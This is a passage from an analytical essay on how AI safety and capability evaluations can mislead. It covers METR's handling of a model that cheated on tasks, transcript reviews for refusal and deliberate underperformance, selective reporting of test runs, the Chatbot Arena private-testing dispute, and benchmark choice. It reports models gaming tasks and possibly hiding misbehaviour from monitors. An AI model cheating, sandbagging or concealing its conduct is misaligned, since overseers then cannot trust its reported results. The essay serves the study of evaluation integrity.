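METR's standard rule is to mark such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes pushed the estimate past 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts the suite. Discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

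Each rule has a flaw. A model that looked up the answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure may underrate the model. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempt out removes evidence from the long tasks, where evidence matters most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

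Another team that reran METR's pipeline with the standard rule might well have got about 11 hours again and could have taken this as confirmation. The rerun would also have copied subtler choices, such as the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats. The choice of rule can also change which model looks more capable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, which is above Sol's 11.3 hours under the standard rule but far below its 71 hours under a different rule.

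METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement was reasonable, but a working measurement would have supported it better. OpenAI, the company under evaluation, had supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to review METR's post. The long-term trend is also weak evidence of whether a particular model has departed from it.

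### METR's later evaluations

METR was also running out of hard tasks, so better cheating detection would not have solved the whole problem. Earlier in June, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Adding longer tasks is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

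In September, METR (2026) asked whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, LMCA, measures how well a model judges arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety. Its dataset contains 1,461 arguments with 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI.

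Unlike the time horizon, the speedrun has no top mark, so a stronger model can always train faster. Testers still have to check that the speedup is legitimate. METR has also used the speedrun to compare the costs of AI agents and people. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the level of spending beyond which an AI agent costs more than people for the same progress. People have achieved speedups of about one percent for an estimated $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing, GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 1 to 1.5 percent.

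Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5.5 remained far from substituting for the company's research staff, and reported that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing was consistent with this. The card also includes METR's summary, with the caution that METR had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's five tasks are therefore not a second measurement of Anthropic's threshold.

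METR's own tests have also become a smaller part of the evidence in some of its reports. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, it relied mainly on the speedrun and on Anthropic's answers. An outsider who repeated METR's tests perfectly would check only part of the basis for either conclusion. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

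### What transcripts reveal

METR could produce three estimates only because it had looked at what the model did in each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute did the same on a larger scale, with 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025, and each puzzle required them to find a hidden string of text. The usual summary is the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55 percent.

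The transcripts showed that one model, which the Institute calls B4, had not engaged with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts. It kept refusing, usually by entering an apology in the tool for submitting answers. Across 710 attempts, B4 used that tool about 60,000 times. These refusals counted as failures in the pass rate, so a reader could have mistaken refusal for inability. The Institute concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve puzzles it had never attempted. A rerun with the same prompts would probably have produced the same refusals and much the same score.

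Other models gave up more gradually, by declaring the puzzle impossible, asking the user for help, or summarising their progress and no longer using their tools. The Institute also found that two models had barely used their reasoning mode, even though the testers had set it to "high". A signed record of the settings would have been accurate but misleading about how the models had worked.

To find these problems, staff first read a sample of failed attempts and noted anything odd. They then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and had another language model label the messages in a subset. The Institute acknowledges that its manual review needed a tighter protocol. Staff also couldn't tell from the analysis which failures different prompts or a better scaffold would have prevented.

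Transcript review works best when models misbehave openly. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. Anthropic similarly checked 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4.6. It reasoned that a model hiding its abilities would probably mention this at least once in its visible reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on those tests, cautions against relying on models to keep revealing this.

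METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's overt cheating, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide it. METR writes that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

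## How much can be gained by running a test many times and showing one result?

A developer that repeats a test in private can choose which result the regulator sees. The developer in the fictional case ran the test six times, got 8, 5, 11, 7, 9 and 10 failures, and submitted only the run with 5. The model failed on 50 of 1,200 requests across all six runs, or 4.2 percent, compared with 2.5 percent in the signed record.

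A signature can't reveal runs the developer left out, because the signing software uses only the submitted file and the secret key. The signature is equally valid whether the file records the only run or the best of a thousand. Hardware attestation has the same limit, since the developer may have made other runs in the enclave or on ordinary machines. Numbering the runs helps only if someone other than the developer keeps the count.

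### The odds of a lucky pass

Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of harmful requests, twice the rate that the regulator's limit of 5 in 200 allows. It will average 10 failures per run, but the count varies by chance, and about 6.2 percent of runs will have 5 or fewer. If q is the chance that one run passes, the chance that k independent runs all miss the limit is (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

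1 − (1 − q)^k

When q, the chance of passing a single run, is 6.2 percent, the chance of at least one pass is about 47 percent in 10 runs and 72 percent in 20. A developer that reruns the test until it passes will need 16 runs on average. The best of ten runs averages 5.6 failures, so a developer that always reports its best of ten will make this model look nearly twice as safe as it is.

The gain depends heavily on how far the model is from the limit:

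| True failure rate | Chance that one run passes | At least one pass in 10 runs | At least one pass in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 19% | 87% | 98% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 47% | 72% |
| 6% | 1.8% | 16% | 30% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

Repeating the test can help a model pass when it is somewhat too dangerous, but it helps little when the model is far too dangerous. A longer test also makes a lucky pass less likely. If the regulator used 2,000 requests and allowed the same proportion of failures, 50, the model that fails 5 percent of requests would pass less than once in a million runs.

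An honest developer might also want to repeat the test. As the top row of the table shows, a model that fails exactly 2.5 percent of the time will still miss the limit in 38 percent of runs, which its developer could reasonably regard as bad luck. The developer of the 5 percent model could tell itself the same thing, and a regulator who saw only the final record couldn't distinguish the two.

Hidden runs also weaken the evidence that a pass provides. On a single run, the 2.5 percent model is about ten times as likely to pass as the 5 percent model, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that the model is the safer one. If the developer shows the best of ten runs, the safer model is only about twice as likely to pass. With 20 runs the ratio falls to 1.4, and a pass is hardly evidence at all. The signed file could be the same in all three cases, so the regulator can't interpret it without knowing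 k, the number of runs.

### When runs are not independent

The formula assumes that the result of one run doesn't affect the next. That is often false when the developer sends the same 200 requests each time. If every request has a 5 percent chance of producing a failure, ten runs give the 47 percent chance of at least one pass calculated above. But the model might instead fail on the same 10 requests every time and never on the other 190. Its failure rate is still 5 percent, but every run has exactly 10 failures, so repeating the test will never produce a pass. In an intermediate case, the model fails half the time on 20 of the requests and never on the rest, and ten runs give a 19 percent chance of at least one pass.

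This developer can get at most 47 percent from ten runs on a fixed set of requests. The real figure would be lower because some requests are bound to be harder for the model to refuse than others. If the developer also sets the temperature to zero, the runs will differ only slightly, because of rounding.

The developer can bring the variation back. If it draws 200 new requests from a large pool for every run, some draws will happen to contain fewer of the hard ones, and the chance of a pass returns to 47 percent. It can also change the instructions that the model receives, the length of its answers or how long it may reason, or test another version of the model. Each of these runs has its own chance of passing, and the formula becomes

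1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₖ)

Suppose a developer tests ten versions, nine that fail 5 percent of the time and one that fails 2.5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 78 percent, mostly because of the better version. If the developer finds that version and releases it, the search has made the public safer. If it releases one of the others, or if one of the others passed by luck, the regulator has been misled even though the result is genuine.

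A developer can make a lucky run repeatable. Software derives its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed. A developer that controls the seed, and has made the server's arithmetic repeatable, can try many seeds in private and publish the one that gives the fewest failures. Anyone who repeats the run with that seed will get the same transcripts and the same 5 failures. A regulator should pick its own seeds, because a rerun with the developer's seed can look like confirmation when it only repeats the developer's choice.

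### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A well-documented case of choosing among private results comes from a ranking of general ability. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that sports rankings also use. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

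P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A model's score is 1,000 plus 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the votes that aren't ties, and one with a 50-point lead should win 57 percent.

In March 2024, LMSYS, which then ran the site, published a policy for unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). A company could enter a model under an anonymous label and leave it there until its rating settled or the company withdrew it. LMSYS would then share the result privately with the company. A company with several versions could therefore test them all, release the best and never publish the other scores.

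In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much companies used this option. From January to March 2025, they used automated software to collect 5,864 of the site's contests and ask the models who they were. They attributed 27 anonymous models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it, and 14 models remained unidentified. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 private variants before making a single model public, in second place.

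Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

#### How large was the advantage?

If all the versions are equally good, the advantage comes only from noise in the votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. They estimate the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of N identical versions as the standard error times √(2 ln N), which gives 17.7 points for 50 versions. This formula overestimates the gain when N is small. The exact expected maximum of 50 normally distributed scores is 2.25 standard errors above the average, or about 14 points. LMArena, which operates the site, puts the gain at about 11 points in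 *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. All three figures correspond to winning only 52 or 53 percent of votes against an equal model, although a few points can still change a model's rank when scores are close.

The larger claims concern versions that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated these too, but their results are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text and an appendix. LMArena reasonably objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of simulated scores behind the 100-point figure. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions. A 50-point gain from 20 versions requires only about 27. Neither simulation shows how much the versions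 that companies actually test differ in quality.

Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the live site. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, they submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well enough in Cohere's own tests to be candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

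LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. Singh and colleagues relied on the same fact, because a company that submits two copies and publishes the higher score benefits from the noise. Four competitors then appear worse than its model when they may not be. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 times its standard error, judging from the published intervals, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate what a company could gain by testing 27 models.

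Singh and colleagues simulated two competing families of models. Family B is better on average but submits only one model. Family A submits several in private and publishes the best, which ranks above B's only entry. A reader would conclude that A makes better models, when A has just had more attempts. LMArena argues that it helps companies find their best models, and that any substantial rise in score has to come from a real improvement. That may be true of A's published model, but it doesn't help a reader compare the companies without knowing that one had more attempts.

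The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. The 2024 policy described anonymous tests and private results, so "undisclosed" is too strong for the arrangement as a whole. But in its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy hadn't made this clear. LMArena says that any provider could submit as many models as the site had room for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew they could submit several at once.

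#### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, shortly after the private tests. The entry on Chatbot Arena was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta had customised this model to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the publicly downloadable version of Maverick, and said they would change their policies.

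With Llama 4, readers could mistake the experimental model's score for the public model's. Publishing a hash of each model would have helped prevent this. Readers also didn't know how many other versions Meta had tested, and they couldn't have learned that from the two hashes.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the problem went beyond the Arena. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the same interview and calls it admitted manipulation, which is stronger than the source supports. LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened, but he wasn't confessing to something he had done. He was leaving Meta when the interview appeared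 and, as The Decoder notes, had said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama.

If his account is right, this is another way to choose among genuine results. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores on each benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it reports the best version's score for each benchmark, it gains about 3 points on each. Every score is accurate for some version, but no single version achieved them all.

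#### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every version's score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised to label a released model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

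The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, goes further than that promise. Any model tested anonymously now gets a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. Once the site starts testing a public model, nobody can pause or stop the test, so a company can't withdraw the model when the votes go badly. A company that lets the public try a model on the site before its official release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. But companies may still test several unreleased versions, and Arena still shares those results privately.

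If a version came first because of a lucky set of votes, that luck won't carry over to new votes, so its score will tend to fall back to its true level. But if a company picked the version that best suited the tastes of Arena's visitors, new votes from the same kind of visitor will favour it again. Readers still can't see how many other versions the company tested.

### What carries over to safety tests

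The same arithmetic applies to any score that varies from run to run, including safety test scores. But neither Singh and colleagues nor LMArena studied safety tests, and the Arena dispute is not evidence that any developer has hidden bad safety results.

The possible gain is larger in the fictional safety test than for identical models on the Arena. After 3,000 votes, noise moves an Arena score by about 6 points, and a 6-point lead means less than one extra win per hundred votes. In a test of 200 requests, noise moves the 5 percent model's count by about 3 failures, and the regulator allows only 5. The Arena also keeps collecting votes after a release, whereas a regulator may have to decide from one run before the release. Because the safety test has a pass mark, a difference of one failure can decide whether a company may sell its product.

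Singh and colleagues could count the runs only because Meta's anonymous models were answering strangers on a public website. A developer that tests its own model on its own machines leaves no such trace, so outsiders would find it much harder to count the runs. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, a 2025 position paper, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues compare AI testing with school and professional examinations, and complain that teams can make unlimited submissions or report results selectively, often within current norms. They propose that outsiders run the tests in a sealed environment and sign the logs. But the outsiders would know about every run only if the developer couldn't also take the test elsewhere. They also propose keeping the questions secret until the test begins, which would make private practice runs less useful.

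Secrecy matters because a developer also learns about the test by running it repeatedly. On the Arena, a company that runs its own model can record the requests visitors send. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, submitting three versions instead of one raised the share of requests collected from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Of the requests sent in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

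To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of it. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, using another model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons. With 30 percent Arena data, the model won 42.7 percent, and with 70 percent it won 49.9 percent. The copy with 70 percent Arena data scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test, than the copy with none (65.9 versus 66.5 percent). LMArena objects that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge doesn't represent the Arena, where people ask new questions and vote on the answers.

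That objection is weaker for the fictional safety test, which is itself a fixed set of questions with an automatic scorer. A developer that runs it privately can see which 10 requests its model answers, train the model to refuse those 10, and run it again. The model will then pass however often the regulator repeats the test, but someone who rewords the requests may get the same help as before. If the developer hides the earlier runs, the regulator doesn't learn that the model was trained on the test, in addition to not learning how much luck affected the result.

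### What silence tells a regulator

A regulator that knows developers can pick their best result may be harder to fool, because it could ask why it has seen only one run and suspect the worst. Economists have studied when this suspicion is enough to make companies disclose everything.

Two papers from 1981, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, give an optimistic answer. Suppose that every developer has exactly one test result, which it can withhold but not falsify, and that the regulator knows this. Each result is a number of failures from 0 to 20, all equally likely. If every developer stays silent, the regulator will assume an average of 10 failures for each, so any developer with fewer than 10 will prefer to show its result. That leaves silent developers with 10 to 20 failures, an average of 15, so those with fewer than 15 disclose too. The average for the rest rises to 17.5,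 and the process continues until only a developer with 20 failures has nothing to gain by disclosing its result. The regulator can therefore infer that a developer that stays silent had 20 failures.

This process requires evidence that a company can hide but can't fake. Digital signatures and attestation seem to help because they make evidence harder to fake, but the process also requires the regulator to know what evidence the company has.

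In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to disclose. A silent manager might be hiding bad news or have no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it.

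Applied to the example, this means that some developers haven't run the test. Let u be the probability that a developer has no result, and suppose that such a developer's model is average. Treating the number of failures as continuous, a developer does best by staying silent when its count is above

20 / (1 + √u)

If every developer has a result (u is zero), the limit is 20 and everyone discloses, as in the 1981 papers. If a quarter of developers have no result, the limit falls to 13.3, and developers with 14 or more failures stay silent. Half of the silent developers have bad results and half have none. The regulator will assume 13.3 failures for all of them, which is correct on average but too harsh on the developers with no result and too lenient on those with bad results. Even if only 1 percent of developers have no result, those with 19 or 20 failures can hide among them.

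When a developer can hide runs, a regulator who has seen one result doesn't know whether there are more. A developer that ran the test only once can't prove that it has nothing more to show, just as Dye's manager with no news can't prove that there is none.

Suppose the regulator believes that half of developers run the test once and the other half run it ten times and show the best result. A pass is then about three times as likely from the 2.5 percent model as from the 5 percent model. That ratio is too low for a developer that ran the test once, for which it should be ten, and too high for one that ran it ten times, for which it should be two. Because the regulator treats both passes alike, a developer that runs the test once has a reason to start running it ten times.

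Developers have more freedom than the managers in Dye's model. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that the standard models cover only a single piece of information, whereas real companies receive several over time, and a manager deciding whether to release one has to consider what might arrive next. A developer with a disappointing result can run the test again rather than wait for better news. Rerunning a test of 200 short requests costs little, but the expense of an evaluation that takes an agent several days would limit the number of hidden runs.

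The regulator could assume that every developer has run the test ten times and lower the limit from 5 failures to 2. The 5 percent model would then have only a 2.3 percent chance of passing at least once in ten runs. But the 2.5 percent model, which the original rule was meant to allow, would pass a single run only 12 percent of the time. Its developer would practically have to repeat the test and pick the best result, which would put developers who ran the test only once at a disadvantage.

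The regulator could also ask each developer how many times it ran the test. A developer that left out runs would then be giving a false answer, which the law can punish more easily than an omission, and the regulator could check the answer against a register of runs. The regulator would have to define a run, though, including whether to count crashed runs, trial runs and runs on earlier versions of the model. Otherwise, the developer in the fictional case could answer "one" in good faith.

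## Who chooses the benchmark, and how far can the choice move the answer?

Suppose the developer in the fictional case stops hiding runs, registers a single run with the regulator in advance, and hands over every transcript. It still chooses the test, which consists of 200 English requests, each a single message to a model without tools. A developer that can't hide a bad result can look for a test that is unlikely to produce one. Even a regulator that fully understands this may approve dangerous models.

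### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much one side can gain by choosing what the other side will learn. In its main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the outcome fully and honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

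Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100, because each is more likely to be innocent. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor can double that number by choosing an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge has no reason to prefer either verdict, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the judge convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent and go free. If the investigation flagged 29 innocent people instead of 30, the judge would prefer to convict everyone flagged.

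So the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent, even though nobody has lied. The investigation also doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases, and following the reports also gives the right verdict in 70, by convicting 30 guilty people and freeing 40 innocent ones.

The gain depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of cases in which the prosecutor's preferred verdict is correct, and t the probability of guilt that the judge requires for a conviction. If p is below t, the best investigation for the prosecutor leads to conviction in a share

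p / t

of all cases. In the example, this is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 percent.

### The same numbers in a release decision

In the fictional case, the developer wants approval just as the prosecutor wants convictions. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe to release. Of the 70 dangerous ones, 40 will help a criminal who simply asks in English, and 30 are dangerous only when they run as agents with a browser and a memory. The English test fails the 40 and passes the other 60. A regulator that approves any model at least as likely to be safe as dangerous will approve all 60, half of them dangerous, even though it has seen every run and the scorer made no mistakes.

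A stricter regulator leaves the developer less to gain. If it requires a 90 percent chance that a model is safe, p / t falls to one third, and the developer's best test passes the 30 safe models and only about three dangerous ones. But the regulator has to know how many dangerous models the test misses. If it wrongly believes the English test catches them all, it will approve the same 60 models and think every one is safe.

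Authenticated evidence doesn't prevent any of this. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the result, and they give medical research as an especially clear real example. Major biomedical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and companies must submit the design of a drug trial to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. Signatures, attestation and a register of runs would put AI evaluations in a similar position. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a persuader facing a rational audience does at least as well under these conditions as under any weaker commitment to honesty, because the audience can rely on the report.

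Some of Kamenica and Gentzkow's other assumptions fit AI less well. Their prosecutor can design any investigation, whereas a developer has to use tests that exist or that it can afford to build. They also assume that the prosecutor knows no more than the judge when choosing the investigation, but a developer has usually experimented with its model for months. If it already knows that the model is dangerous only as an agent, it may choose the English test for that reason, and the regulator should treat the choice as a warning. Also, not every developer cares only about approval. In a second example, about a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a fully informative study is best for the lobbyist if the two sides' interests are close enough. A developer that would have to pay for any harm might similarly want an accurate test.

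### When the regulator chooses

A regulator that picked the test could include agents, and with a perfect test it would approve exactly the 30 safe models. If it lacks the staff to design tests, it can still influence the developer's choice of test by committing to an approval rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who could promise to acquit whenever any doubt remained would force the prosecutor to reveal everything. No AI safety test removes all doubt, so a regulator that required certainty would never approve a model. A milder version of the rule would require a 90 percent chance that the model is safe.

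The regulator could also add a small check of its own. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a little extra information helps a judge who thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. Suppose the regulator's check catches half of the dangerous models and never fails a safe one. Of the 30 dangerous models that passed the English test, 15 would fail this check, and the regulator's correct decisions would rise from 70 to 85.

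A developer that expects the check can choose an easier test. If that test lets through 60 dangerous models, the check removes 30, and the regulator again faces 30 safe models and 30 dangerous ones. It approves all 60, and its correct decisions return to 70. The check helps against such a developer only if it catches more than four sevenths of dangerous models, because fewer than 30 then remain even if the developer's test catches none.

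### How much results differ between existing tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* gives an idea of how much a developer could gain by choosing among tests already in use. In its latest version, dated 1 October 2026, David Gringras of Harvard University tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on four public benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias. Many of its questions tempt the model to guess from a stereotype when the passage doesn't contain the answer.
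- TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives truthful answers to factual questions.
- A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.
- A set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user has said.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, analysed 60,112 scored responses, and published a table of departures from the plan.

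When the models answered directly, 90.8 percent of their responses counted as safe on BBQ, compared with 33.8 percent on the sycophancy questions. Across the study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in results, while the choice of scaffold explained 0.5 percent. A company that wanted a high safety score would therefore gain much more, on average, by choosing its benchmark than by choosing its scaffold.

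The benchmarks measure different things. A model can be free of social bias and still flatter its users, so 91 percent and 34 percent may both be accurate. Either figure is misleading when a developer presents it as "the safety score". The 0.5 percent is also an average of effects that include large ones in opposite directions. One scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

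#### Changing the answer format

Gringras also ran a smaller experiment that kept the questions the same and changed the format. Five of the models answered 220 questions, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. Higher figures in the table are better. MMLU measures general knowledge, and the other three tests measure safety.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
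| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Whether a model passes can depend on the format of the test. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 gave 12 bad answers out of 120 in the multiple-choice format and one out of 120 in the open format. If the regulator in the fictional case applied its 2.5 percent limit to these results, it would block the model based on the multiple-choice format and approve it based on the open format.

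The format can also change which model comes first. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1 to 42.1 percent in multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 won by 75.0 to 60.0 percent in open answers. Either company could have published an accurate chart with its own model on top. But Opus 4.6 led by 49.0 to 42.5 percent in the main experiment's roughly 500 multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5.2's lead on the smaller set may be due more to the particular 70 questions than to the format.

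Gringras warns that the format gaps don't isolate the effect of format on the models. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones, so part of each gap could come from the judge. This distinction matters more to a researcher who wants to know why the scores differ than to a regulator, who receives one score from one combination of format and scorer and can't see what another combination would have given.

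#### Changing the scorer

Searching answers for typical refusal words is cheaper than having a language model read each one. Gringras compared the two methods on the refusal benchmark and found that the keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In one, the rate at which information leaked between scaffold steps was 39.3 percent by keyword search and 4.4 percent by language model. In another, switching methods turned a 14.2-point change in DeepSeek V3.2's results into a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction.

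An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used the keyword program, although the registered plan called for a language model. Gringras has since returned to the plan and disclosed the departure. Readers could compare the first version with the registered plan, which an ordinary evaluation wouldn't have.

#### Limits of the study

Gringras tested only bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the handling of refusals. Regulators worry more about models helping with weapons or hacking and about models deceiving people, and the study doesn't show whether tests of these are equally sensitive to format. The scaffolds were also simpler than those in commercial products and had no web search.

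Another limit is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The scaffold that splits questions lowered the overall safety score by 7.3 points with Opus in the data and by 5.6 without it, so that finding doesn't depend on Opus. But Opus could still have subtler advantages, such as prompts in a style that suits it. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

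The study doesn't settle whether a regulator could avoid the choice by averaging the benchmarks. Gringras estimated the reliability of such an average at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so it could be almost useless or quite reliable. Gringras advises against basing a release decision on the average, which seems right until somebody narrows that range.

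### A growing supply of tests

Developers have more and more tests to choose from. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46 percent of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and 15 more benchmarks appeared in the first two months of 2024. They also describe evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, a problem known as "safetywashing". A developer that picks such a benchmark can report better safety with every new model, even if only the model's ability has improved.

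Governments also rely on benchmarks. Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing a systemic risk and therefore face stricter duties. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that no benchmark is neutral, because each one combines technical decisions with judgements about what matters. A regulator doesn't profit when a model passes, which is a good reason to prefer its choice of benchmark to the developer's, but its choice isn't neutral either, and it can still pick a test that measures the wrong thing.

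### What a biology quiz can show

To judge whether a test has construct validity, a regulator first has to say precisely what the test should measure. Branford and Kraft describe a framework that separates a broad idea, an exact definition of it, the test and the score. For biology, the broad idea might be "biological risk". One exact definition is the claim that access to the model makes a novice with no laboratory training more likely to succeed in producing a virus. The test might be a set of multiple-choice questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and the score is the share of correct answers. The score supports the claim about novices only if models that answer more questions correctly also give novices more practical help.

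Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition at all. For slightly less than half, the creators had published no argument or evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Even a careful researcher can mistake what a test measures. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy but later realised that it tested knowledge of AI, with questions such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. Gringras replaced the set but kept the old one for comparison. A signed record of the original test would have confirmed that the models answered those questions, but the test would still have been wrongly labelled as measuring sycophancy.

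A high score on a biology quiz shows that a model can recognise correct answers to expert-written questions, which is a good reason to investigate further. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a novice doesn't get a list of possible answers. The novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, recognise bad advice, find the right materials and do the work by hand. A low score is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge the quiz covers, but the model might still help a novice plan the work or use the equipment.

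### Trials with novices

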